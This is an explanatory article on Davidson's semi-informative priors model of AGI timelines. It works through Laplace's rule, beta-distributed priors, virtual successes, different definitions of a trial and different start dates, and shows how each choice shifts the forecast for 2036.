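# Constant per-trial probability in AI timeline models and how much it matters for the forecast

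## Forecasting AI from a run of failed trials

A forecast of AI timelines estimates when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive. Most forecasters start from beliefs about the technology, such as how fast AI systems are improving, how much computing power a machine would need to match a brain, or which breakthroughs are still missing. A forecast can also start from little more than the history of failed attempts. Researchers have been trying to build AGI since the 1950s without success, and one can treat that history as a run of trials that might have succeeded but all failed. If every trial has the same chance of success, and nobody knows what that chance is, one can use a short, old calculation to turn the run of failures into a probability of success next year, or in any span of years after that.

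The fullest version of this approach is Tom Davidson's *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (2021), written when he was a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). Its central assumption is a constant chance of success per trial, as if the researchers of 1957 were as likely to produce AGI within the year as those of 2020. Hardly anyone believes this, and Davidson himself calls the assumption unrealistic and lists it among the model's weaknesses. He keeps it because he thinks his forecast depends mainly on the numbers he puts into the model.

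### The question

In one thought experiment, a hermit goes into isolation in 1956, the year of the Dartmouth conference, which most people consider the start of AI as a field. Once a year, the hermit learns how many years of researchers' work and how much computing power ("compute") have gone into AI so far, and that nobody has built AGI yet. In 2021, what probability should the hermit give to AGI being built by some later year?

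Davidson defines AGI as computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more money than the human would cost. A collection of narrow programs counts if together they can do all of these tasks. A machine that did everything a good lawyer does, but at a hundred times the fee, would not qualify.

The hermit's isolation is meant to settle which evidence the forecaster may use. He is allowed to know that a serious scientific field set out to build AGI, that science and engineering have produced many impressive technologies over the last few centuries, and that most of the relevant experts think AGI is possible in principle. He is not allowed to know anything about what AI systems can do or how they work. He also can't use estimates of how much progress the field has made toward AGI, comparisons between AI systems and the brain, or the dates that AI researchers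 expect. Forecasters call this an outside view, which judges a project by the record of similar projects and ignores the plans for the project itself.

The result is a prior, meaning the probability a person holds before looking at the more specific evidence. It is a degree of belief, not a measured property of the world. Davidson suggests that someone who ends up at 5% can then ask whether the evidence the hermit lacked raises the figure, lowers it, or has no clear effect. The exercise is not useful when the missing evidence is very good. For example, nobody needs a prior over the next iPhone's release date once Apple has announced it.

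The report uses the year 2036 throughout because Davidson wanted a figure to compare with an earlier estimate. In 2016 Holden Karnofsky, the chief executive of Open Philanthropy, had put the chance of transformative AI within twenty years at more than 10%.

### Laplace's rule

A trial is one unit of effort that might produce AGI, most simply a calendar year. The model assumes that every trial has the same probability p of success and that trials are independent, like tosses of a biased coin. Forecasters don't know p, but each trial gives them a little more evidence about it.

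The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked through a problem of this form. He asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow, given that a person knows nothing about the universe except that it has risen on each of the last N days. The obvious estimate, the share of those days on which it rose, is 100% for any N, which is far too confident after three sunrises. Applied to AI, the same method gives a zero probability of success next year, and the estimate stays at zero until somebody succeeds.

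Laplace represented the person's ignorance about p by treating every value between 0 and 1 as equally likely before the first day. Each sunrise then shifts belief towards the higher values. After N sunrises, the average value of p, which is also the probability of a sunrise tomorrow, is (N + 1)/(N + 2), or four fifths after three sunrises.

For AI, the run consists of failures, and the rule says that after n failures and no successes, the next trial succeeds with probability 1/(n + 2). If the true chance of success is p, then n failures in a row have probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The rule gives all values of p equal weight before the trials, so after the failures each value has weight (1 − p)ⁿ. The average of p under these weights is the integral of p(1 − p)ⁿ from 0 to 1, which is 1/((n + 1)(n + 2)), divided by the integral of (1 − p)ⁿ over the same range, which is 1/(n + 1). The quotient is 1/(n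 + 2).

An easier way to remember it is to imagine two observations before the real ones, one success and one failure, and then take the share of successes among all of them. The general model described below consists almost entirely of such imagined observations.

Laplace did not think that his formula gave the real odds of a sunrise. He added that anyone who understands what governs the days and seasons should be far more confident that the sun will rise. The rule suits someone who knows only the count of past outcomes, and the hermit of 1956 is designed to be close to that position.

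From the start of 1957 to the end of 2020 there were 64 years without AGI. Laplace's rule therefore gives 1/66 for 2021, about 1.5%. To get to the end of 2036 takes 16 years, and the chance that all of them fail is

65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81.

Each denominator cancels the numerator after it, which leaves 65/81, or 80%. The probability of AGI by 2036 is the other 20%.

The factors in that product creep upwards, because each further failure is evidence that p is small. This is easy to misread as a change in p. Epoch AI, in *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022), a plain-language guide to the report from a group that studies trends in AI, keeps the two apart: p is a fixed feature of the model, and the probability of AGI next year is the forecaster's current belief about it. (The guide counts 65 failures, since it starts a year later, and so gets 1/67.)

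Davidson rejects the 20%, mainly because Laplace's starting point implies that the people at Dartmouth should have given AGI a 50% chance of arriving within their first year. He uses the same method with different numbers.

### Four inputs

Anyone who applies Laplace's rule to AI makes four choices, possibly without noticing. In the general model, the forecaster has to set each one as an input.

The first-trial probability is the probability a forecaster assigns, before any trials, to the first one succeeding. Laplace's rule sets it at 1/2. When each trial is a calendar year, Davidson prefers a value between 1/1000 and 1/100, or 1/300 if he has to pick one number.

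A forecaster must also decide how firmly to hold that first estimate, which she can again express as pretended observations. If she starts at 1/300, she might reason as though she had already watched 300 trials and seen one success, or as though she had watched 3,000 and seen ten. The starting estimate is the same, but 64 real failures lower it much less in the second case. The report calls these pretended successes virtual successes. There is one in the first case, as in Laplace's rule, and there are ten in the second. The fewer there are, the faster real failures lower the estimate.

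The start-time is the date from which the model counts failures. Nobody in 1856 was running a research programme to build AGI, so its absence then is very little evidence about how hard AGI is to build. Davidson mostly uses 1956, but he also tries other dates, including 2000, roughly when computing power comparable to a brain's first became affordable on a very large budget.

The last choice is how to define a trial. A trial can be a calendar year, a 1% increase in the total years of work that researchers have put into AI, or a 1% increase in the compute behind the largest AI system to date. Under the last two definitions, a boom in AI produces many trials in a single year instead of one.

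Statisticians call Laplace's flat prior uninformative because it favours no value of p over any other. Setting the four inputs by common sense and by the record of comparable projects (reference classes) adds some information, though not much, which is why the title includes the word "semi-informative".

### The update rule

The general model replaces Laplace's flat line with a curve from the family of beta distributions. Each curve shows how much belief each value of p from 0 to 1 gets, and is determined by two counts, the number of successes and the number of failures. One success and one failure give the flat line. One success and 299 failures give a curve that is highest at zero and drops quickly. Larger counts in the same proportion give a narrower hump, which represents more confidence about p.

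Beta distributions are convenient because they reduce Bayesian updating to addition. Updating generally means reweighting every possible value of p, but if the starting curve is a beta distribution, the correct curve after a failed trial is another beta distribution with one more failure in the count.

The update rule follows in two steps. Let the first-trial probability be 1/N and the number of virtual successes v. The forecaster is then pretending to have seen v successes in vN trials. After n real failures there are v successes in vN + n trials, so the share of successes is v/(vN + n). Divide top and bottom by v, and the chance that the next trial succeeds is

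1/(N + n/v).

With N = 2 and v = 1, this is Laplace's rule again. In the denominator, N reflects how hard AGI looked at the outset, and n/v is the amount the failures have added since. The forecast depends mostly on the starting opinion while n/v is small compared with N, and mostly on the failures once n/v is much larger.

Davidson shows what v does with a forecaster who starts at 1/100 and then learns of 50 failed years, and later of 50 more:

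| Virtual successes | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance for the next year, at the start | 1/100 | 1/100 | 1/100 | 1/100 | 1/100 |
| After 50 failures | 1/600 | 1/200 | 1/150 | 1/125 | 1/105 |
| After 100 failures | 1/1100 | 1/300 | 1/200 | 1/150 | 1/110 |

He thinks both ends of the table are unreasonable. Fifty failures would not greatly surprise someone who expected a 1% chance each year, so a fall to 1/600 is an overreaction. A hundred failures are somewhat surprising (at a steady 1% a year they would happen about 37% of the time) and should lower the estimate further than 1/110. So small a change would make sense only for a forecaster who had many close precedents and already knew fairly precisely how hard AGI was. He prefers values between 0.5 and 1, and uses 1 in most of the report, partly because it makes the arithmetic much easier.

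With one virtual success, the rule is just 1/(N + n), so the forecast depends only on the sum of N and n. For example, a forecaster who started at 1/10 and has seen ten failures gives the next trial the same 1/20 chance of success as a forecaster who started at 1/20 and has seen none. Both will also update in the same way on later results.

### From one trial to many

A forecast for 2036 needs the chance of success somewhere in the next k trials. For one virtual success there is a closed form. The next trial fails with probability (N + n − 1)/(N + n), the one after it with probability (N + n)/(N + n + 1), and so on. Multiply k of these together and nearly everything cancels, as it did with Laplace's rule. The chance that all k trials fail is (N − 1 + n)/(N − 1 + n + k), so the chance that at least one succeeds is

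k/(N − 1 + n + k).

N − 1 is the number of virtual failures, so the formula divides the number of trials still to come by the sum of virtual failures, real failures and trials still to come.

Now take the version with calendar years, a start in 1956 and a first-trial probability of 1/300. N is 300, n is 64 and k is 16:

16/(299 + 64 + 16) = 16/379 = 4.2%.

That is about a fifth of what Laplace's rule gave for the same period, and only the first-trial probability has changed. With N = 2, the formula gives 16/81, which rounds to the earlier 20%. The chance for 2021 alone drops from 1/66 to 1/364.

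The formula also helps in judging whether a first-trial probability is sensible, since few people have an intuition about what 1/300 means. When n is zero, as it was in 1956, and k is N − 1, the formula gives a probability of exactly one half. A forecaster who starts at 1/300 therefore gives even odds to AGI within 299 years of Dartmouth, by 2255, and a 25% chance (100/399) to AGI within the first hundred years of effort.

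The 4.2% comes from a single set of inputs. In 2021, Davidson averaged over several sets, using different definitions of a trial and giving some weight to AGI being impossible. His central forecast was an 8% chance of AGI by the end of 2036, with a range of 1% to 18% from other inputs he found plausible. His central forecast for 2100 was 20%.

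## A constant chance and a falling forecast

In the 4.2% forecast, the forecaster's estimate of p, the constant chance of AGI in any given year, falls from 1/300 for 1957 to 1/364 for 2021.

Davidson uses a weather example to show how an estimate can fall while the underlying chance stays constant. A traveller lands in a country she knows little about and wonders how often it rains there. If she begins with an estimate of 1/2 for the chance of rain on a given day (and one virtual success), ten dry days lower it to 1/12. The climate has not changed, but she has learned that she is probably somewhere dry. Likewise, p is constant in the AI model, so the falling estimate doesn't mean that researchers had become worse at building AGI by 2021.

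In statistics, the hazard is the chance that the next trial succeeds, given that all the earlier ones failed. Someone who knew p would use p as the hazard in every trial, but anyone else has to average the values they think p might have, weighting each by how likely they think it is.

### If p were known

Suppose the hermit knew that p was exactly 1/300. He would then learn nothing about future trials from past failures. The probability that the first success comes in trial n, after n − 1 failures, is p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹. This is the geometric distribution, and its continuous counterpart is the exponential distribution that physicists use for radioactive decay. An atom that has survived for a thousand years is no more likely to decay in the next year than a new one. Likewise, the hermit's forecast of the remaining wait would be the same in 2021 as it was in 1956.

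The general model approaches a constant chance as the number of virtual successes grows. Davidson rejects a constant chance because a forecaster who started at 1/300 would still give a 1/300 chance of success in the next year after 10,000 years of failure.

If p is unknown, the waiting time has a beta-geometric distribution, which is an average of the geometric distributions for each value of p, weighted by how likely the forecaster thinks that value is. With one virtual success and a first-trial probability of 1/300, the chance of still having no AGI after Y years of effort is 299/(299 + Y). If p is known to be 1/300, that chance is (299/300)^Y. The two right-hand columns below are Davidson's figures, and the other column uses the formula for a known p.

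| Years of effort | No AGI yet, p certainly 1/300 | No AGI yet, one virtual success | No AGI yet, half a virtual success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 61% | 67% | 71% |
| 300 | 37% | 50% | 58% |
| 600 | 13% | 33% | 45% |
| 1,200 | 2% | 20% | 33% |
| 2,500 | 0.02% | 11% | 24% |
| 10,000 | practically 0 | 3% | 12% |

All three forecasters give AGI a 1/300 chance of arriving in the first year. Their long-run forecasts differ because only the first forecaster has ruled out small values of p, under which AGI could easily still be missing after a thousand years. Over the sixteen years from 2021 to 2036, the forecasts differ only slightly. The forecaster who is certain about p gives AGI a 5.2% chance of arriving in that period, and the one who uses one virtual success gives it 4.2%.

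With half a virtual success, 1.1% of the probability lies beyond 1.2 million years. Davidson says he has no strong intuitions about such remote chances and finds the range broadly acceptable. (Some of his figures for one virtual success are wrong this far out. For 150,000 years he prints 0.02%, but his formula gives 0.2%.) Even with one virtual success, the tail is long enough to make the average waiting time infinite, although the median is only 299 years, so a forecaster using this curve has to quote the median or the chance by a given year.

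After a long enough wait, the curve is almost the same as a Pareto distribution, a type of power law. In that distribution, the chance that success comes before the wait has doubled is the same however long the wait has already lasted. With one virtual success, that chance is a half. Davidson thinks this is unreasonable near the start, since it makes success in the year after one failed year as likely as success in the 30 years after 30 failed ones. His own inputs give a chance of 1/301 in the first case and 8% in the second. After 300 failed years, they give 33% for the next 300, and after 3,000 failed years, 48% for the next 3,000. By then the forecast depends almost entirely on the length of the wait rather than on the starting opinion.

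### Why the estimate has to fall

The estimate falls whenever p is constant and the forecaster is at all unsure of its value, even if the prior is not a beta distribution.

Suppose there are 1,000 research projects. Half are fairly easy, with a 10% chance of success each year, and half are hard, with a 2% chance. Each project's chance stays the same from year to year. In the first year 50 of the easy projects and 10 of the hard ones succeed, so the success rate is 6%. That leaves 450 easy projects and 490 hard ones. In the second year about 55 of these 940 succeed, or 5.8%. After twenty years the rate is down to 3.2%, and it keeps falling towards 2% because the easy projects tend to finish sooner, leaving mostly hard ones. A forecaster with a single project, who can't tell which kind it is, should put its chance of success in the next year at 6% at first, 5.8% after one failed year, and 3.2%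 after twenty.

The general proof is short. Let m be the forecaster's current average for p, and let V be the variance of her beliefs about p, meaning the average squared distance from m. A trial fails with probability 1 − p, so after a failure she multiplies the weight on each value of p by 1 − p. Her new average for p is the old average of p(1 − p) divided by the old average of 1 − p. The average of p² is m² + V, which makes the top of the fraction m − m² − V. The bottom is 1 − m. Dividing gives

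m − V/(1 − m).

One more failure therefore lowers the estimate by V/(1 − m). The variance V is zero if the forecaster is certain of p and positive otherwise, so any uncertainty about p makes the hazard fall after every failure.

For the research projects, m is 0.06 and V is 0.0016, since both possible values lie 0.04 from the average. The drop is 0.0016/0.94, or 0.17 percentage points, from 6% to 5.83%. Laplace's flat prior has an m of 1/2 and a V of 1/12, so the first failure lowers the estimate by 1/6, from 1/2 to 1/3. With Davidson's preferred inputs, V is only about 0.000011, so the first failure lowers the estimate from 1/300 to 1/301. Using ten virtual successes instead of one would cut both V and the drop to about a tenth.

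A very small yearly increase in p would reverse these last drops. At 1/300 with one virtual success, a failed year lowers the estimate by about a third of one percent of its value. If p grew by 0.4% a year, for example from 0.3333% to 0.3347%, the hazard would rise instead of falling. The gentle decline in the forecast therefore depends on p being almost exactly constant, so it is not much of a prediction about AI.

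### What a constant chance rules out

Some common views about AI don't fit a constant chance, whatever the forecaster believes about its size. One is that AGI became easier to build as the field matured, since the proof above shows that the hazard can't rise from one trial to the next. By Davidson's own figures, the price of computing fell by a factor of about 100 billion between 1956 and 2020, so anyone who thinks computing power matters would expect a year's work to have had better odds in 2020 than in 1956. Epoch AI points out that assuming a constant chance looks worse the earlier one starts counting trials. If they began in ancient times, a year then would have had the same chance of producing AGI as a year today.

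Davidson accepts that the chance was very low at first and then rose, as it does in models where several achievements have to accumulate. He doesn't think it could reasonably have stayed very low for thirty years, given how little anyone knew about the difficulty of the task. He also doesn't think it should keep rising indefinitely. If researchers had worked on AGI for 500 years and failed, it would be odd to become more confident of success with each further year. That seems right for a field that old, but AI research had been going for only 64 years in 2021.

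A constant chance also makes the first year the most likely one for AGI to arrive. AGI can first appear in a later year only if every earlier year fails, so later years are less likely even when p is known. When p is unknown, they are less likely still, because each failure lowers the forecaster's estimate of p. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, a forecaster at Dartmouth should have given 1957 a probability of 0.333% and 1970 a probability of 0.306%. About 300 years in, the chance that nobody has succeeded yet is one half and the hazard has halved, so a single year gets a quarter of the probability that 1957 got.

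Davidson concedes that a falling forecast is wrong for the early decades. He finds it intuitive that AGI had a better chance in 1970 than in 1957, and says that nobody would have built it in the first three years. How much this matters depends on the first-trial probability. His model gives a 1% chance of AGI in those three years and 3% in the first ten. Laplace's rule gives 50% for 1957 alone and less than 0.5% for 1970.

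A deadline is harder to accommodate. Suppose a forecaster in 1956 was 90% sure that AGI would exist within a hundred years. Because the hazard can't rise, AGI can't be more likely to arrive in the second fifty years, given that it hasn't arrived already, than in the first fifty. The chance of no AGI in the whole century is 10%, so the chance of none in the first fifty years is at most the square root of 10%, or 32%. She must therefore give AGI at least a 68% chance of arriving by 2006, whatever her prior over p. With one virtual success, she must give it 82%, and she reaches even odds after eleven years.

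Davidson finds the same problem with compute. He imagines someone who is sure that developing AGI takes at least 10²⁰ computing operations, and 90% sure that it takes no more than 10⁴⁰. If each tenfold increase is a trial and there is one virtual success, she must give more than 50% to AGI by 10²³ operations, after three of the twenty steps, and more than 75% by 10²⁹. For such cases he recommends instead a distribution that spreads its probability evenly over the steps.

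A forecaster who assumes a constant chance can't single out a period in the middle either. Davidson's example is the belief that AGI will probably arrive between 2050 and 2070. At the start of 2021, a forecaster could give those 21 years a probability of at most 20%, whatever she believed about p. She would reach that maximum if she were certain that p was about 2.6% a year.

These conflicts don't all count equally against the model. A forecaster needs specific evidence about AI to be confident of a deadline or of a particular pair of decades, and the hermit has none. Davidson argues that it would have been unreasonable in 1956 to consider any particular stretch of the 21st century especially likely or unlikely. A forecaster needs much less evidence to think that a research field is unlikely to succeed in its first year.

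### Does the order of the trials matter?

Nobody can measure p, the chance that AI research succeeds in a given year, and it may not exist. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti, who held that probabilities are only degrees of belief, showed in the 1930s that a forecaster doesn't need to assume that it does.

A forecaster treats trials as exchangeable if she gives the same probability to any two records with the same number of successes and failures, whatever their order. Laplace's rule does this. For example, it gives a success followed by two failures a probability of 1/2 × 1/3 × 1/2, and two failures followed by a success 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4, both of which equal 1/12. De Finetti proved that anyone who treats an endless series of trials as exchangeable has the same probabilities as someone who believes in a constant, unknown p and has some prior over it. Conversely, anyone who believes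 in such a p and has a prior over it treats the trials as exchangeable. Assuming a constant p therefore amounts to assuming that the order of successes and failures carries no information, and people can debate that without first agreeing on whether p is real.

Applying this to AGI requires a hypothetical, since the first success ends the series. Suppose each year from 1957 to 2020 was a separate attempt, made with the knowledge and machines of its time, and the hermit learns that exactly one of these 64 attempts would have succeeded. If the trials are exchangeable, he has to consider 1957 as likely as 2020 to be the successful year, which hardly anyone would believe.

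The reason is that research accumulates. If a key is in one of a hundred drawers, someone opening them one at a time has a 1/100 chance of finding it in the first and a 1/99 chance in the second if the first was empty. If she gets to the last drawer, she is certain to find it there. Each failure removes a possibility, so the hazard rises. AI researchers are in a somewhat similar position when they learn that an approach doesn't work, and they also inherit the approaches that did work, so a year of research in 2020 did not repeat the same trial as a year in 1957.

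The chest also gives a reason for a falling estimate. The searcher's chances improve with each empty drawer because she knows there are a hundred. If she has no idea whether there are a hundred, ten thousand or a million, each empty drawer is also evidence that the chest is large, and after enough of them she should lose hope of finding the key soon. So the hazard can fall in a cumulative search too if the searcher is unsure enough about the size of the task, and the hermit is very unsure about it.

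Davidson briefly defends the constant chance, calling the assumption "more understandable" because the framework deliberately leaves out the details of AI research. The hermit never hears what the researchers tried or learned in a given year, so he has no reason to give any trial a better chance than another.

This defence is convincing only for some pairs of years. The hermit of 2021 can't say whether 2025 or 2035 will be closer to the decisive discovery. He knows that the numbers of researchers and computers keep growing, but he can allow for that by counting more trials in a busy year. He can, however, compare 1957 with 1970 without knowing anything about AI, because he knows that ambitious technical projects take time and rarely succeed in their first year. Davidson relies on the same knowledge to reject Laplace's 50%. It is also a reason to give 1957 a lower chance than 1970, but with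 a constant p the hermit can only lower his estimate for both.

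## What counts as a trial and when counting starts

Even if the chance of AGI per trial is constant, the chance of AGI in a given year depends on how many trials the year contains. Suppose a trial is a 1% increase in the compute behind the largest AI training run so far. If the record grows by 60% in a year, that year contains 47 trials, because 1.01^47 is about 1.6. If the record grows fourfold the next year, that year contains 139 trials, and AGI is almost three times as likely to arrive in it, although the chance per trial is the same. Someone who thinks a year of research was more likely to produce AGI in 2020 than in 1956 can therefore keep the chance per trial constant and define a trial so that 2020 contains more of them.

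The size of a trial matters less than what it measures, except under Laplace's rule. That rule gives a 91% chance of AGI within ten years of Dartmouth with one-year trials, 83% with two-year trials and 99% with one-month trials, because the first trial gets even odds however short it is. Davidson avoids this by choosing the first-trial probability to fit a judgement about a longer period. For example, a 10% chance of success in the first 20 years requires 180 virtual failures with yearly trials, since 20/(180 + 20) is 10%, and 2,160 with monthly trials. In the formula k/(N − 1 + n + k), switching to monthly trials multiplies N − 1, n and k by twelve, so the forecast stays the same.

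The forecast does change if the trials measure research or compute instead of time, because these have grown at very different rates.

### A 1% increase in research

Calendar-year trials give 1957 as much weight as 2019, when about 22,400 AI researchers published papers. Davidson rejects the obvious remedy, which is to treat each researcher's year of work as one trial, because of what it implies for a field that grows exponentially. If the field grows by 11% a year, each year adds about 11% to the n researcher-years already worked. Once the real failures far outnumber the virtual ones, the chance of success in the next year is about 0.11n/(n + 0.11n), or 10%, and it would stay there even after a thousand years of growth without success.

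He prefers to define a trial as a 1% increase in the total researcher-years so far, and he justifies this with a model of research that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995. Let A be the level of AI technology and L the number of researchers. Technology then grows at the rate

dA/dt = δLA^φ,

where δ is a constant and φ describes how past progress affects present work. If φ is positive, earlier discoveries make researchers more productive. If it is negative, each new idea is harder to find than the last.

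To get from this equation to the trial definition, divide both sides by A^φ and add up over time. The right-hand side becomes δR, where R is the total number of researcher-years so far. The left-hand side becomes A^(1−φ)/(1 − φ), provided that φ is below 1 and technology started from almost nothing. Rearranging gives

A = [(1 − φ)δR]^(1/(1−φ)).

So A is proportional to a fixed power of R, and a 1% increase in R always raises A by the same percentage. If φ is 0.5, for example, the power is 2 and the increase in A is 2.01%.

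Some evidence supports the condition that φ is below 1. If φ were 1, the growth rate of technology would be δL, and doubling the number of researchers would double that rate. But in the twentieth century the number of researchers grew exponentially while technology advanced at a roughly steady percentage rate.

To connect this to AGI, Davidson needs the further premise that each 1% rise in A has the same unknown chance of yielding AGI. Together with the equation, this implies that each 1% rise in R also has a constant chance of yielding AGI. Going from 1,000 to 2,000 researcher-years is then as likely to produce AGI as going from one million to two million.

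Davidson acknowledges that the premise isn't trivial. One could instead assume that equal absolute increases in A have equal chances of success, which would make each successive 1% increase more likely to succeed than the one before. He finds this unappealing because impressive breakthroughs don't seem to become more frequent with each 1% of progress. The alternative assumption would also limit the forecaster's uncertainty about the difficulty of AGI to far fewer orders of magnitude. These are judgements about how ignorant the forecaster should be, and economic data on φ can't settle them.

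With this definition, a field that grows at a steady exponential rate has the same number of trials every year. If growth stops, trials become less frequent, and eventually each takes 1% of all the time since research began. In Davidson's example, the number of researchers grows by 4.3% a year until 2100 and then stays constant. The chance that AGI still hasn't been developed after 10,000 years of effort is then 51%, compared with 3% when each calendar year is a trial.

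### Converting the first-trial probability

If the first-trial probability is 1/300 for a year of research, it should be far lower for a 1% increase in research, because a single year may contain ten such increases. To convert it, Davidson asks how fast a field would have to grow for the calendar-year forecast to seem right. He chooses 4.3% a year, the average growth in the effective number of researchers in the United States from 1930 to 2014. He then sets the new first-trial probability to roughly 1/1,300, so that the two definitions give the same forecast for every date if the field grows at this expected rate.

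AI research has grown faster than that. Davidson's central figure is 11% a year. It comes from the *AI Index 2019*, a yearly survey of the field, which reports that the number of peer-reviewed AI papers grew by 11.4% a year over two decades. Papers are only a stand-in for researchers, and his other sources suggest rates from 3% to 21%.

The effect on the forecast is easiest to see if an "ordinary year" means a year in which the field grows by 4.3%. A year of 11% growth contains as many trials as 2.48 ordinary years, which is the logarithm of 1.11 divided by the logarithm of 1.043. The 64 years of failure up to 2020 then count as 159 ordinary years, and the 16 years to 2036 count as 40. With the original 299 virtual failures, the forecast is

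40/(299 + 159 + 40) = 8.0%,

almost exactly Davidson's 7.9%. The calendar-year forecast was 4.2%.

Faster growth raises the forecast only modestly, because it adds past failures as well as future trials. At 21% growth a year, the forecast is 11%. However fast the growth, as long as it is steady, the forecast can't exceed 16/(64 + 16), or 20%, because the 16 years from 2020 to 2036 contain a fifth of the trials between 1956 and 2036.

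The doubling from 4% to 8% depends on treating 11% annual growth as unusually fast. Some research fields have grown by as much as 8.6% a year, and Davidson's forecast is 5.1% if he takes that as the expected rate. A forecaster who thinks young, ambitious fields normally grow quickly has already allowed for most of AI's growth when she chooses 1/300 as the probability for a calendar year.

### A 1% increase in the largest training run

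For compute trials, Davidson uses the same research model but replaces total researcher-years with the compute used in the largest training run so far. He still assumes that each 1% rise in A has an equal chance of success. He would have preferred to count all compute used in AI research, but that is harder to measure and forecast.

To convert the first-trial probability again, Davidson needs to know how many doublings of compute are worth one doubling of research. OpenAI had found that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given performance on ImageNet, a test of image recognition, by a factor of 44 in seven years, or about five and a half halvings. At 11% growth, total researcher-years roughly double in the same period, so one doubling of research seems to be worth about five and a half doublings of compute. Davidson uses five. The evidence is thin because it comes from a single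 benchmark, and he admits that his framework doesn't strictly allow the conversion.

At 4.3% growth, research takes about 16.5 years to double. One doubling of compute is worth a fifth of that, or 3.3 ordinary years. Davidson starts from a project that spent $1 on compute in 1956 and ends with GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI trained in 2020 for an estimated $4.6 million. In between, the price of compute fell by a factor of 100 billion. The record therefore doubled nearly 59 times, which counts as 193 ordinary years of failure. (Starting from $10 or $100 would add only one or two percentage points to the forecast.)

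For the years to 2036, Davidson assumes that compute becomes another hundred times cheaper. He combines this with a conservative assumption, that spending on the largest run reaches $100 million, and an aggressive one, that it reaches $100 billion. The table with his aggressive results carries the heading "$100 million" by mistake. The conservative path contains about 11 doublings, worth 36.5 ordinary years, and the forecast is

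36.5/(299 + 193 + 36.5) = 6.9%.

The aggressive path contains 21 doublings and gives about 12%. The forecast also depends on how many doublings of compute one doubling of research is worth. The conservative forecast would be 13% if it were worth one and 4.4% if it were worth ten.

Davidson's central figure for compute trials is higher, at 15%, because he averages these results with three versions that take their scale from biology. These measure compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. One gives a 50% chance of AGI by 10²⁴ FLOP, an estimate of what a human brain performs in its first thirty years. Another gives a 50% chance by 10⁴¹ FLOP, an estimate for all nervous systems over the course of evolution, and starts counting at 10²¹ FLOP, about two weeks of a brain's activity. The last spreads its probability evenly over the orders of magnitude between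 those two limits. With equal weight on conservative and aggressive spending, the four versions range from about 10% to 22%.

His central forecasts for AGI by 2036 are therefore 4% with calendar-year trials, 8% with research trials and 15% with compute trials. All three assume a constant chance per trial.

### When to start counting

All three definitions also need a date or an amount of compute from which failures count. Besides 1956 and 2000, Davidson tries 1945, when the first digital computer appeared, and 1650, roughly when philosophers began trying to represent rational thought as a system of symbols. He also considers the argument that people have always tried to automate their work, and that counting should therefore start in 5000 BC. With calendar-year trials and one virtual success, his forecasts for 2036 at four first-trial probabilities are:

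| Counting starts in | At 1/1000 | At 1/300 | At 1/100 | At 1/50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5000 BC | 0.20% | 0.22% | 0.22% | 0.23% |
| 1650 | 1.2% | 2.3% | 3.3% | 3.7% |
| 1945 | 1.5% | 4.1% | 8.4% | 11% |
| 1956 | 1.5% | 4.2% | 8.9% | 12% |
| 2000 | 1.5% | 4.8% | 12% | 19% |

With a first-trial probability of 1/300, moving the start from 1956 to 2000 removes 44 failures, which lowers the denominator from 379 to 335 and raises the forecast from 4.2% to 4.8%. At 1/1000, the 44 failures make almost no difference because there are already 999 virtual ones.

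Starting the count slightly later therefore changes the forecast little, and Davidson suggests doing so as a partial answer to the objection that nobody could have built AGI in the 1950s. If the field had no chance of success in its first ten years, one can start counting in 1966, which gives a forecast of 4.3%. He concedes that the real chance would have risen gradually instead of jumping from zero in 1966.

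The forecasts for a start in 5000 BC are tiny because 7,020 failures outweigh any reasonable first-trial probability. They also rest on an absurd view of the past. Someone in 5000 BC who gave AGI a 1/300 chance of arriving in the first year, and treated all years alike, should have been 96% sure that it would arrive before 1956.

Davidson addresses this by giving ancient years less weight. He tries weighting each year by world population, by the percentage growth of the world economy, and by the rate of technological progress, which he estimates from growth in French GDP per person. In each case he sets the average weight of the years from 1956 to 2020 at 1, so the count for that period stays the same.

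| Weight of each year before 1956 | Trials from 5000 BC to 1956 | Forecast at 1/300 | Forecast at 1/100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 168 | 2.9% | 4.6% |
| Economic growth | 220 | 2.7% | 4.0% |
| Technological progress | 139 | 3.1% | 5.0% |
| Zero | 0 | 4.2% | 8.9% |

Almost seven thousand years now count as between 139 and 220 trials, and the forecast at 1/300 recovers from 0.22% to about 3%. In effect, Davidson has changed the definition of a trial again. With the first weight, for example, the constant chance applies to a given number of people living for a year, so a year in antiquity has a much smaller chance of producing AGI than a modern one.

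With one virtual success, starting from a first-trial probability of 1/300 and counting 139 failures before 1956 gives exactly the same forecasts as starting in 1956 with a first-trial probability of 1/439. A forecaster who wants to account for the ancient attempts can therefore keep the 1956 start and use a slightly lower probability for the first year.

Late starts matter most when the first-trial probability is high. Davidson's largest forecasts combine the two:

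| Trial | Central forecast | High first-trial probability | High first-trial probability, start in 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar year | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| 1% more research | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| 1% more compute | 15% | 22% | 28% |

For research and compute, the last two columns are also based on faster growth than the central forecasts. A late start already has half the weight in the 15% and 22% for compute, so that row rises less at the end.

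In the research row, the high forecasts use a first-trial probability of 1/100 and a growth rate of 16%, at which each year counts as about 3.5 ordinary years. That probability contributes 99 virtual failures, and the years from 1956 to 2020 add 226 real ones, so the forecast depends mostly on the record of failure. Starting the count in 2000 cuts the real failures to 71 and raises the forecast from 15% to 25%. With a first-trial probability of 1/1000 and the same growth rate, the later start would raise it only from 4.4% to 5.0%.

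The late start can even outweigh a much higher estimate of the compute AGI requires. The version with even odds of AGI at 10⁴¹ FLOP gives a higher probability for 2036 than the version with even odds at 10²⁴, 13% against 8.9% on the conservative path. This is because the first version's failures covered fewer than three orders of magnitude of compute by 2020, while the second's covered more than seventeen.

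A forecaster can consistently hold both views if she thinks AGI is fairly easy for anyone with enough compute and nobody had enough before 2000. But she needs a separate reason for the 1/100, because Davidson's estimates of the first-trial probability describe research fields in the years after their founding, and AI was already 44 years old in 2000. The late start would raise his high forecast for research trials from 15% to 25%, and half a virtual success would lower it to 9%. He takes both possibilities about equally seriously, so he keeps 15%.

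### The compute path since 2020

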